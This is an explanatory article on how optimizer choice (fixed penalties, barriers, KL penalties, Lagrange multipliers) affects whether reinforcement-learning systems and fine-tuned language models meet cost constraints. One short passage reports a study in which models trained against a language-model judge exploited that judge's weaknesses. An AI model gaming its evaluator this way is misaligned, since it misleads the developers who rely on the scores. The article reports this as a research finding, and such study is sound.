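# How the choice of optimizer changes whether learned systems honour their constraints

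## What it means for a learned system to honour a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, the result gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Developers train walking robots, driving software and language models this way. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

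Most tasks involve something to achieve and something to avoid, and it helps to measure both. Reward is the quantity that training is meant to increase, such as deliveries completed or questions answered well. Cost is the quantity that a constraint restricts, such as collisions or harmful answers, and the cost limit is the highest expected cost that the constraint allows.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine before training and trips pay enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. The developer could instead set a maximum acceptable collision rate and train the car to stay within it.

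Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced those tasks, gave two reasons for preferring the limit. First, nobody can check before training whether a given fine will produce the intended level of safety. Second, safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. They also addressed the objection that constraints may only relocate the problem of saying what one wants, since a badly written cost function produces an unsafe system however well training enforces it. They replied that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from one task to the next. They offered the benefits of this approach as conjecture.

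### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward that policy π collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. (Many papers multiply later steps by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that they count for less.) The problem is then:

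maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

With several constraints, each has its own cost and limit, and a policy is feasible only if it stays within every limit. A common choice is to set the cost to 1 if something forbidden happens in an episode and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the violation rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the limit a percentage that a developer can choose directly.

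A delivery robot has two routes to the same address. The short route crosses a restricted zone and has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The long route avoids the zone and has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of its trips, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. If the limit on expected cost is 0.10, the best feasible policy is p = 0.10, because a larger p breaks the limit and a smaller p earns less reward.

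The best policy here is a random mixture of two routes. In a Markov decision process without constraints, some deterministic policy (one with no randomness) is always optimal. Constraints remove that guarantee. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-state example in which the only optimal policy chooses between its actions with equal probability. By a classical result, which *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) restates and sharpens, an optimal policy under n constraints needs to mix at most n + 1 deterministic policies, so one limit needs at most two routes. A training method that could produce only deterministic policies would have to choose between p = 0 and p = 1, and would get no reward if it respected the limit.

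### On average, in every episode, or at every step

"Cost at most 0.10" can mean quite different things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven versions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and three readings cover most of what matters in practice.

The constrained Markov decision process above uses the average reading, in which expected cost must stay within the limit but individual episodes may exceed it. A robot with p = 0.10 complies, although one trip in ten enters the zone. On the per-episode reading, total cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Each trip costs either 0 or 1, so a limit of 0.10 rules out the short route, and the only feasible policy is p = 0. On the per-step reading, the cost at each step must stay under a threshold, which may change, as a speed limit does along a road.

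The stricter readings are closely related. Wachi and colleagues show that a per-episode limit is equivalent to a per-step limit with a moving threshold, namely whatever remains of the episode's budget. A robot that may spend ten seconds per trip in the zone and has used seven may spend three more. (The argument requires that costs are never negative, so that nothing can refill the budget.)

An intermediate version, the chance constraint, limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. The expected number of violations per episode is never smaller than that probability, so a policy that averages at most 0.10 violations per episode also keeps the share of episodes with a violation at or below 0.10. The reverse does not hold, because if one episode in fifty contains ten violations and the rest contain none, the share is only 0.02 but the average is 0.20.

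Stricter readings usually reduce reward, according to the Wachi survey and as the robot's drop from 0.10 to 0 illustrates. They are also harder to enforce. In *Safe RLHF*, an early application of constrained training to language models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first required every answer to every prompt to have an acceptable cost. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which lets a very harmless answer offset a harmful one. The average reading is among the most popular in the field, so a paper's claim that a system satisfies its constraint probably refers to the average.

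### During training or only afterwards

A constraint can apply to the finished system, to every policy the system follows during training, or to both. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training because it has not yet learned what to do. The flailing harms nobody in a simulator, but it could harm people working next to the arm.

Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training, typically through per-step constraints. For several well-known algorithms that require a constraint to hold only on average, their survey lists no theoretical guarantee of safety either during or after training.

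Ray and colleagues recommend measuring compliance both during training and at the end. They record the average cost per episode, which at the end of training shows whether the final policy complies, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, even though the steady run is clearly preferable. The distinction matters less for language models, since harmful answers sampled during fine-tuning normally reach only the programs that score them, and people will use the finished model.

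### The boundary and the price of a tighter limit

The constraint boundary is the set of policies whose cost equals the limit. The best feasible policy often lies on this boundary. Suppose a policy's cost is below the limit and some infeasible policy earns more reward. Following the infeasible policy in a small, randomly chosen share of episodes raises the expected reward, and if the share is small enough, the expected cost stays within the limit. The original policy was therefore not the best feasible one. The argument does not apply when no infeasible policy earns more reward, for example because the fastest route already avoids the zone.

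The reward-cost frontier shows the highest achievable reward at each cost limit, so choosing a limit means choosing a point on the frontier. The slope at that point is the rate at which the highest achievable reward falls as the limit is tightened. For the delivery robot, the frontier is a straight line with slope 1, so lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the highest achievable reward by 0.05 per trip.

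Frontiers in less artificial tasks are not so even. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measured them on eight simulated tasks, training policies on each with 25 different fixed weights on cost and ten random seeds per weight, then plotting the results. In a task where a robot circles inside a bounded area, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 10 restricts a great deal and a limit of 150 very little. In a button-pressing task, the slope stayed roughly constant. For a simulated hopping robot with a speed constraint, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

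An exact frontier can never become steeper as the limit loosens, because choosing at random between two policies at the start of each episode reaches any point on the straight line between them. The second steep stretch in that last shape must therefore come from the policies the training runs happened to find, or from smoothing noisy results. Measured frontiers show what a particular training method achieved, which may fall short of what the task permits.

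### Cost is an estimate

If the best policy is on the constraint boundary, a small error determines whether a system is feasible. Some error is unavoidable because developers can't observe expected cost directly, so they estimate it by averaging over a number of runs of the policy.

Suppose the robot's true share of short trips is 0.12, which violates the limit. About one time in three, a test of 100 trips will still show ten or fewer short trips, so the robot will appear to comply. For a robot exactly at the limit, the standard error of such a test is 0.03, almost a third of the limit. With 10,000 trips, it falls to 0.003.

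One response is to require a margin below the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) tests a trained language model on held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on its cost. The bound is the average measured cost plus an allowance that grows with the spread of the measurements and shrinks with their number. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. At 95 per cent confidence, this kind of test would pass the delivery robot if six trips in a hundred were short and fail it if seven were. The margin therefore reduces reward, and the assurance it gives is a probability, which more data can raise but never bring to certainty.

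Training also adds variation, because the same method started from a different random seed produces a different policy. In one of Spoor and colleagues' comparisons, a method averaged a cost of 23.4 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6, against a limit of 25. The method complied on average, but a developer who trained only one system could easily have got one that exceeded the limit.

### How training changes a policy

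Much of the work on constrained training uses policy gradients. The procedure runs the current policy and calculates each action's advantage, which is the difference between how the action turned out and the outcome expected from that situation under the policy. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected outcome. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Cost can have its own critic and its own advantage, with the sign reversed, because an action that costs more than expected should become less likely (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

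Language models need an extra stage, because no simple formula scores an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They then used the harmlessness rankings, along with labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, to train a cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

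Maximising a learned reward tends to degrade a language model's answers, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before this fine-tuning. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers sampled from the tuned model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero if no probabilities have changed. If fine-tuning removed answers that made up half of the reference model's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

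Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. It came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, and Girgis and colleagues describe it as the dominant critic-free approach to fine-tuning language models. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer i, with reward r_i, the advantage

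A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In GRPO, if one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The advantage depends on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods use.

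Policy gradients and GRPO improve a policy on a single score, but they don't specify how to handle a reward, a cost and a limit together. Here, "optimizer" means the rule that does this by turning measurements of reward and cost into changes to the system. Engineers often use the same word for gradient routines such as SGD and Adam, which compute the individual parameter changes, but two training runs can use the same routine and still differ in whether they stay within the limit. The following sections compare five families of optimizers: penalties, Lagrange multipliers, projection, lexicographic objectives and rank-based population search.

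## Fixed penalties and barriers

The simplest way to train on a reward and a cost together is to subtract one from the other. The developer chooses a penalty coefficient c before training, and training maximises the weighted sum

J_R(π) − c·J_C(π)

This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, which any reinforcement learning method can handle without changes. However, the cost limit d does not appear in the formula, so the developer has to find a value of c for which the trained policy ends up at or just under the limit.

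For the delivery robot, reward and cost are both p, so the weighted sum is (1 − c)p. If c is below 1, the sum rises with p, and the best policy takes the short route on every trip (p = 1). If c is above 1, the best policy never takes it (p = 0). At c = 1 the sum is zero for every p, so 0.10 scores no better than any other value. No coefficient makes the best feasible policy the only optimum, and raising c from 0.99 to 1.01 would cut the violation rate from 100 per cent to zero.

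*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every location. If the weights make a visit to either region earn as much as a visit to the base, every policy gets the same score. With any other weights, the equal-probability policy is not among the highest-scoring ones.

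A weighted sum works better when the reward-cost frontier is curved. The best policy for a given cost weight c is at the point where the frontier's slope equals c. On a curved frontier each slope occurs at only one point, so the right c leads to the right policy. But the developer doesn't know the slope in advance. Where the frontier is nearly straight, as in much of the circling task that Spoor and colleagues measured, a small change in c could change the trained policy's cost a lot.

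### Penalties that depend on the limit

The weighted sum penalizes all cost, including cost within the limit. Three other penalties depend on the limit, and they lead the robot to different places.

| Penalty | What training maximises | Best p | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified | p − c·max(0, p − 0.1) | 0.10, if c is above 1 | 0.10 for c = 20 |
| Quadratic | p − (c/2)·max(0, p − 0.1)² | 0.1 + 1/c | 0.15 for c = 20 |
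| Logarithmic barrier | p + (1/t)·log(0.1 − p) | 0.1 − 1/t | 0.09 for t = 100 |

With the rectified penalty, short trips up to the limit incur no penalty. Each one beyond it adds 1 to the reward and subtracts c, so the robot does best by stopping exactly at the limit whenever c is above 1. This is an exact penalty, meaning that a finite coefficient gives the exact solution of the constrained problem, provided the coefficient exceeds the slope of the frontier at the limit. A Lagrange multiplier, a weight adjusted during training, should reach the same value as that slope.

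Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought this penalty to constrained reinforcement learning by adding it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They proved that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if c is at least as large as the largest multiplier, a condition that *CSPO* (2026) repeats. The robot example shows that c should be strictly larger, because at c = 1 every p from 0.10 to 1 gets the same score.

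Each update uses data from the previous policy, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to the coefficient c. They therefore tried raising c gradually, up to a cap. They also found that putting the advantages on a common scale let one fixed c work well across different tasks. On simulated tasks, they reported that their method earned higher reward and complied better with constraints than several earlier constrained methods.

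When measurements are noisy, a large coefficient also makes the robot more cautious. Suppose training measures the robot's cost in batches of 100 trips and penalises any excess. A compliant robot will sometimes be penalised for an unlucky batch. The best p is now the one at which an extra short trip would incur the penalty with probability 1/c. This is still close to 0.10 for c = 2, but about 0.06 for c = 20.

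The rectified penalty also has to apply to the average cost. Every short trip exceeds the limit by 0.9 and every long trip complies, so penalising each trip's excess separately would make the objective p − 0.9cp. This is a weighted sum again, and the robot would jump between p = 1 and p = 0.

The quadratic penalty is smoother, which suits gradient-based training, but it leaves the robot outside the limit. The penalty for a very small excess is smaller still, so exceeding the limit slightly always brings a net gain. The excess is roughly the slope of the frontier divided by c. Raising c to 1,000 would bring the robot to 0.101, but such a steep penalty makes training harder. A developer could instead set the target below the real limit. With c = 20, a target of 0.05 gives p = 0.10, but choosing that target requires knowing the slope.

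The logarithmic barrier adds a term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the robot stops short of the limit. In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) used this barrier for interior-point policy optimization, which is also built on PPO. They proved that with m constraints the barrier lowers the reward by at most m/t, provided that some policy has a cost strictly below every limit. With t = 100, the robot loses exactly that much, earning a reward of 0.09 instead of 0.10. In their experiments, a larger t gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence, and they suggested a binary search for a suitable t.

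A barrier needs a feasible starting policy, because the logarithm is undefined once the limit is exceeded. A robot that begins by choosing routes at random has p = 0.5, so it has no objective to improve. Zhang and colleagues criticized interior-point policy optimization for this, since it needs a separate recovery phase if training starts outside the limit. Noise continues to cause the problem even when the policy is within the limit. At p = 0.09, about four in ten batches of 100 trips would contain ten or more short ones, and the software would need some rule for handling those batches.

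### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weighted sum is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticise penalties on the cost itself but exempt classical penalties on violations, such as the rectified and quadratic ones, which they regard as principled methods for constrained problems.

Their main theoretical example is to choose x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57) to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = 0.52, where cos(x) is 0.87. The fixed-penalty version minimises the weighted sum cos(x) + c·sin(x), whose graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = 1.57, where sin(x) is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which is feasible but gives the worst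 possible value of cos(x). Setting c to the problem's Lagrange multiplier, 0.58, puts the top of the arch at the correct x, which makes it the worst choice for minimising the weighted sum.

This can't happen in a convex problem, where the loss and the cost are both convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. In such a problem, the point where the loss and the cost balance is a minimum of the weighted sum, and Ramirez and colleagues prove that the multiplier is a correct coefficient. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, and the researchers note that checking whether the trade-off curve has the wrong shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

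The example assumes that the system must choose a single x. If it could toss a coin to choose between x = 0 and x = 1.57, its average cost and average loss would both be 0.5, and a loss of 0.5 is better than 0.87. The trade-off would then be a straight line, as it is for the delivery robot, and the weighted sum would fail because of ties. The argument about shape therefore applies most directly to systems that can't randomise, such as a network that must fit in a certain amount of memory. It also applies in reinforcement learning if training can't find the mixtures that would straighten the frontier.

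Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty coefficients take a lot of work to tune. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 coefficients from 0 to 100, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it between 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. They then replaced the fixed coefficient with a learned multiplier and used the same 20 numbers as its step size, which controls how fast it changes. Fifteen of them reached the target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The fixed coefficient of 2.15, which came closest to the target, gave an accuracy of only 74 per cent.

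This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, but it doesn't show that no coefficient would work. The successful multipliers all settled at about 1.83 or slightly above, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a suitable coefficient in that gap.

They also counted the training runs needed to get a network that classifies handwritten digits using at most half of its weights. Two initial runs, with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5 and 25.3 per cent of the weights active. Five more runs narrowed the range until a coefficient of 0.221 gave 50.5 per cent, within their tolerance of one percentage point. Seven runs would take a lot of compute for a large model, and earlier work that they cite solved the same kind of problem in one run. Overshooting did little harm in this task,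 though, since training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in every run, including the one that left only a quarter of the weights active.

Their third argument is about accountability. A developer who raises a cost limit from 0.10 to 0.15 has visibly relaxed a requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning, and there may be no stated limit to check the result against.

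Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to their position:

- A penalty may describe the problem better when there is no meaningful threshold, as with a mild preference for shorter answers. They accept this and limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements.
- Fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. They reply that learned multipliers fit into the same training software and added only about 5 and 2 per cent to training time in two tests, and that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
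- Constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge. This happened in their own cos/sin example until they damped the multiplier's updates, which introduced further settings to choose.
- A system that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. They agree, and point out that penalties have the same weakness.

There are strong reasons not to use a weighted sum where a limit exists, but they aren't enough to choose between a learned multiplier and a rectified penalty. A rectified penalty includes the limit, so the objection about accountability doesn't apply to it. It is also easier to tune than a weighted sum because a range of coefficients works, although noise and large updates narrow that range in practice.

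### The KL penalty as a softened constraint

The KL penalty used in language-model tuning makes the objective a weighted sum of the reward and a penalty for distance from the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, either keeps the penalty coefficient β constant or adjusts it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. A constant β is a fixed penalty, while adjusting β is closer to a constraint because the developer chooses the distance itself.

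*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) formulates reinforcement learning fine-tuning as maximising reward among policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most δ. It describes the usual KL penalty as this constraint moved into the objective.

Here the penalty can do the same job as the constraint. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. That policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to 0.73 and the KL divergence is 0.11. With β = 0.5, the figures are 0.88 and 0.33, and with β = 0.2 they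 are 0.99 and 0.65. As β falls, the divergence rises smoothly towards 0.69, so each limit between 0 and 0.69 corresponds to exactly one β. This does not hold for the robot because its cost rises in proportion to its reward, whereas each further gain in reward in this example requires a larger increase in divergence than the last.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may stray from a target mix. For any limit that is above zero and tight enough to matter, some penalty coefficient gives the same unique best policy as the constraint. If the mix has to match the target exactly, a finite coefficient is generally not enough.

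These results show that a suitable coefficient exists but don't give its value, which depends on the scale of the reward. If a new reward model doubled every score, β would have to double to keep the same policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best β changed with the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance fell sharply as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter one, performance was more robust to reductions in β and even improved at a smaller value.

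A fixed penalty coefficient may not suit a whole training run. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, discusses a related KL penalty, with coefficient β, on the change made by each update. It explains that an earlier method, trust region policy optimization, used a hard limit instead because one value of β rarely performs well across different problems, or even throughout training on a single problem.

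Ma and colleagues compared a standard KL penalty with no constraint, using a language model with 3 billion parameters on dialogue and programming tasks. Without a constraint, reward rose and then dropped suddenly as the model's outputs degenerated. With the KL penalty, training stayed stable, but reward and divergence both levelled off early. Ma and colleagues then had the reference model make minimal corrections to each answer, and trained the new model towards the corrected version only when the correction earned a higher reward. Reward kept rising with this method, even though the model moved much further from the reference. The new term was still a penalty with a fixed weight, so the improvement came from changing what was penalised.

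Limiting a model's distance from its reference model is also a poor substitute for limiting bad behaviour. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to score well with a language-model judge, then evaluated them with a stronger judge. The models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar extent whether the KL weight, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, was 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

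### Replacing a learned multiplier with a fixed penalty

Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) keeps a language model's average harmfulness under a limit by learning a multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces that multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty. If the average harmfulness of a batch of answers exceeds the limit, training adds the harmfulness gradient with a weight of 20. Otherwise, training uses only the reward, the usual KL penalty and a term that preserves what the model learned from example answers.

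Pandit and colleagues object to learned multipliers because they need tuning and make training unstable. They also argue that the available guarantees for learned multipliers apply to an average over many versions of the policy, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. A fixed penalty avoids updating the multiplier, and its guarantee applies to a single policy. The method still doesn't make every answer safe because, like Safe RLHF, it limits only the average cost.

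Under their theorem, if rewards never exceed R_max in size, a penalty weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess cost of the best penalised policy at or below ε. The proof compares that policy with the best feasible one and assumes the latter's reward is at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires twice the weight. The guarantee is also loose at the weight they used, which was 20. Their cost scores run from 0 to 1, and they treat scores below 0.5 as safe. With a limit of 0.5, the excess can never be more than 0.5, so their weight guarantees something new only if R_max is below 10. They say that their algorithm does not use R_max and that a moderate weight works well in practice, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

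Those experiments also used a new cost model. Pandit and colleagues argue that because Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons between answers, it can give a harmless answer a high cost merely because another answer was more harmless. They instead trained a classifier on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on Safe RLHF's data and tested both models on 1,000 examples. The Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers, while theirs wrongly flagged 22.

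To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained a policy with each combination of cost model and training rule. They tested the four policies on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and had people judge the results.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
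| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. Human judges did too on Pandit and colleagues' own prompts, where the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. The penalty therefore seems to have improved safety beyond what the better cost model achieved.

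It is less clear whether the penalty enforced the limit more accurately. The comparison measures how many answers were safe, and a policy can score well by keeping its average cost far below the limit. An average cost of 0.4 would satisfy a limit of 0.5 even if two answers in five had the maximum cost, so a policy that answers safely nine times in ten may well be far below the limit. The comparison also used only one trained policy for each combination, so it does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

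Pandit and colleagues' tests of other weights support this. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. In theory, any weight above the threshold for an exact penalty should lead to the same policy, so the extra caution at 30 probably comes from noisy batches and large corrections during training. Pandit and colleagues list having to choose the weight for each task as a limitation, and suggest looking for a weight that adapts during training without becoming unstable.

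## Lagrange multipliers and why they oscillate

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on cost that changes during training. It rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. This lets the developer set the limit directly instead of guessing which weight will produce it, but the weight and the policy keep reacting to each other and may never settle.

### From a constraint to a price

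The method starts from a function called the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the distance from the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose that, for any given policy, an opponent picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds d, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the reward. Choosing the policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original constrained problem, which becomes

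max over π of [ min over λ of L(π, λ) ]

Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They find the best policy for each λ, and then look for the λ that makes this best value as small as possible:

min over λ of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

The reversed problem is more convenient. With λ fixed, the inner step is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The outer step involves only one number per constraint. Write D(λ) for the inner maximum, known as the dual function. D is convex, and its slope at λ is d minus the cost of the best policy for that λ. Moving λ downhill with step size η, and stopping it at zero, gives the update

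λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Training then alternates between two updates. One improves the policy on J_R − λJ_C with the current λ, and the other measures the policy's cost and adjusts λ. Researchers call these methods primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy update is usually a few gradient steps, because training to completion for every value of λ would take too long. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed weighted sum is the special case η = 0, where λ keeps its starting value.

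The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier, λ, as a learned price of violating the constraint. For the delivery robot, a short trip earns a reward of 1 minus λ, so it is worth taking only while λ is below 1. At the solution, λ equals the slope of the reward-cost frontier. If the best policy meets the limit with room to spare, λ falls to zero. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating as a warning sign.

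### The delivery robot's ten-step cycle

The robot's reward and cost are both p, the share of trips that use the short route, and the limit is 0.10. Suppose the robot responds optimally to the current multiplier λ and takes the long route in a tie. It then chooses p = 1 if λ is below 1 and p = 0 otherwise. With η = 0.5, each step at p = 1 raises λ by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and each step at p = 0 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

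The multiplier starts at λ = 0 and climbs to 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35 while the robot takes the short route on every trip. At 1.35, the short route is no longer the better choice, so the robot switches to the long one and the multiplier falls gradually to 0.95. From there, the system repeats the same ten steps indefinitely.

| Step in the cycle | Multiplier | Policy | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
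| 1 | 0.95 | p = 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | p = 0 | 1.35 |
| 3 to 9 | 1.35 down to 1.05 | p = 0 | 1.30 down to 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | p = 0 | 0.95 |

The average of p over the cycle is exactly 0.10, the best feasible value, but no policy in the cycle has that value. One of the ten policies violates the limit on every trip, and the other nine earn nothing. These repeated swings between violation and excessive caution are called multiplier oscillation.

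A smaller step size doesn't stop the oscillation. With η = 0.05, each rise in the multiplier is 0.045 and each fall is 0.005, so it still takes nine falls to cancel one rise. The multiplier stays much closer to 1, between 0.995 and 1.04, but the policy swings just as far. The robot also takes the short route for the first 23 steps of training instead of the first three.

### Averaged policies and the last policy

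The exact average is no coincidence. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so if it starts at zero and never hits the floor at zero again, then after T steps

average cost − d = λ_T / (ηT)

If the multiplier hits the floor, the average excess can only be smaller than this. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The robot's multiplier never exceeds 1.40, so the robot's average cost after 1,000 steps is at most 0.1028.

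Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version for a system that keeps updating the multiplier and responds optimally to each value. If some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, and the measurements are bounded and unbiased, then the long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the gap between cost and limit at any step. For the robot, this bound is 0.20, twice the best feasible reward, but the actual shortfall is zero.

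The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, not each policy in it. In the monitoring task from the previous section, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the method, the policy in one region jumped between always leaving and always staying. The robot did not spend the required third of its time there in any of the plotted stretches, but the average over all of them was exactly a third.

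This matters because developers usually deploy a single policy, often the last one. A developer who stopped the robot's training at a random point in the cycle would have a 90% chance of getting a robot that never uses the short route and a 10% chance of getting one that always does.

Saving all ten policies and choosing one at random before each trip recovers the average, p = 0.10, exactly. With large neural networks, this means storing and serving many copies. Averaging the networks' parameters instead can give a very different p. Suppose the robot computes p from a single parameter θ as 1/(1 + e^−θ), with θ = 10 for the policy that almost always takes the short route and θ = −10 for the other nine. The average parameter is −8, which gives p = 0.0003. Convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods typically cover only the random choice among saved policies, although *Last-Iterate Convergence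 for Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists several recent methods with guarantees for the final policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, so that it can respond immediately to any value. The deployed system then measures how well it is meeting its constraints and adjusts the multiplier as it runs. They tested this on a task where the system had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. The approach suits requirements on how a system divides its time, since the system can make up a shortfall later. It is poorly suited to preventing collisions, because the multiplier rises only after a collision has happened.

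### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Reversing the order of the maximum and minimum can change the answer. The reversed problem's value is never lower than that of the original, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero under two conditions:

- Rewards and costs are bounded.
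- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

The theorem also assumes that training can choose among all policies, including randomised ones.

The result is not obvious, because constrained reinforcement learning isn't convex in the policy. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any mixture of two policies' shares, some policy produces that mixture. The frontier therefore has no dents, which means there is no gap.

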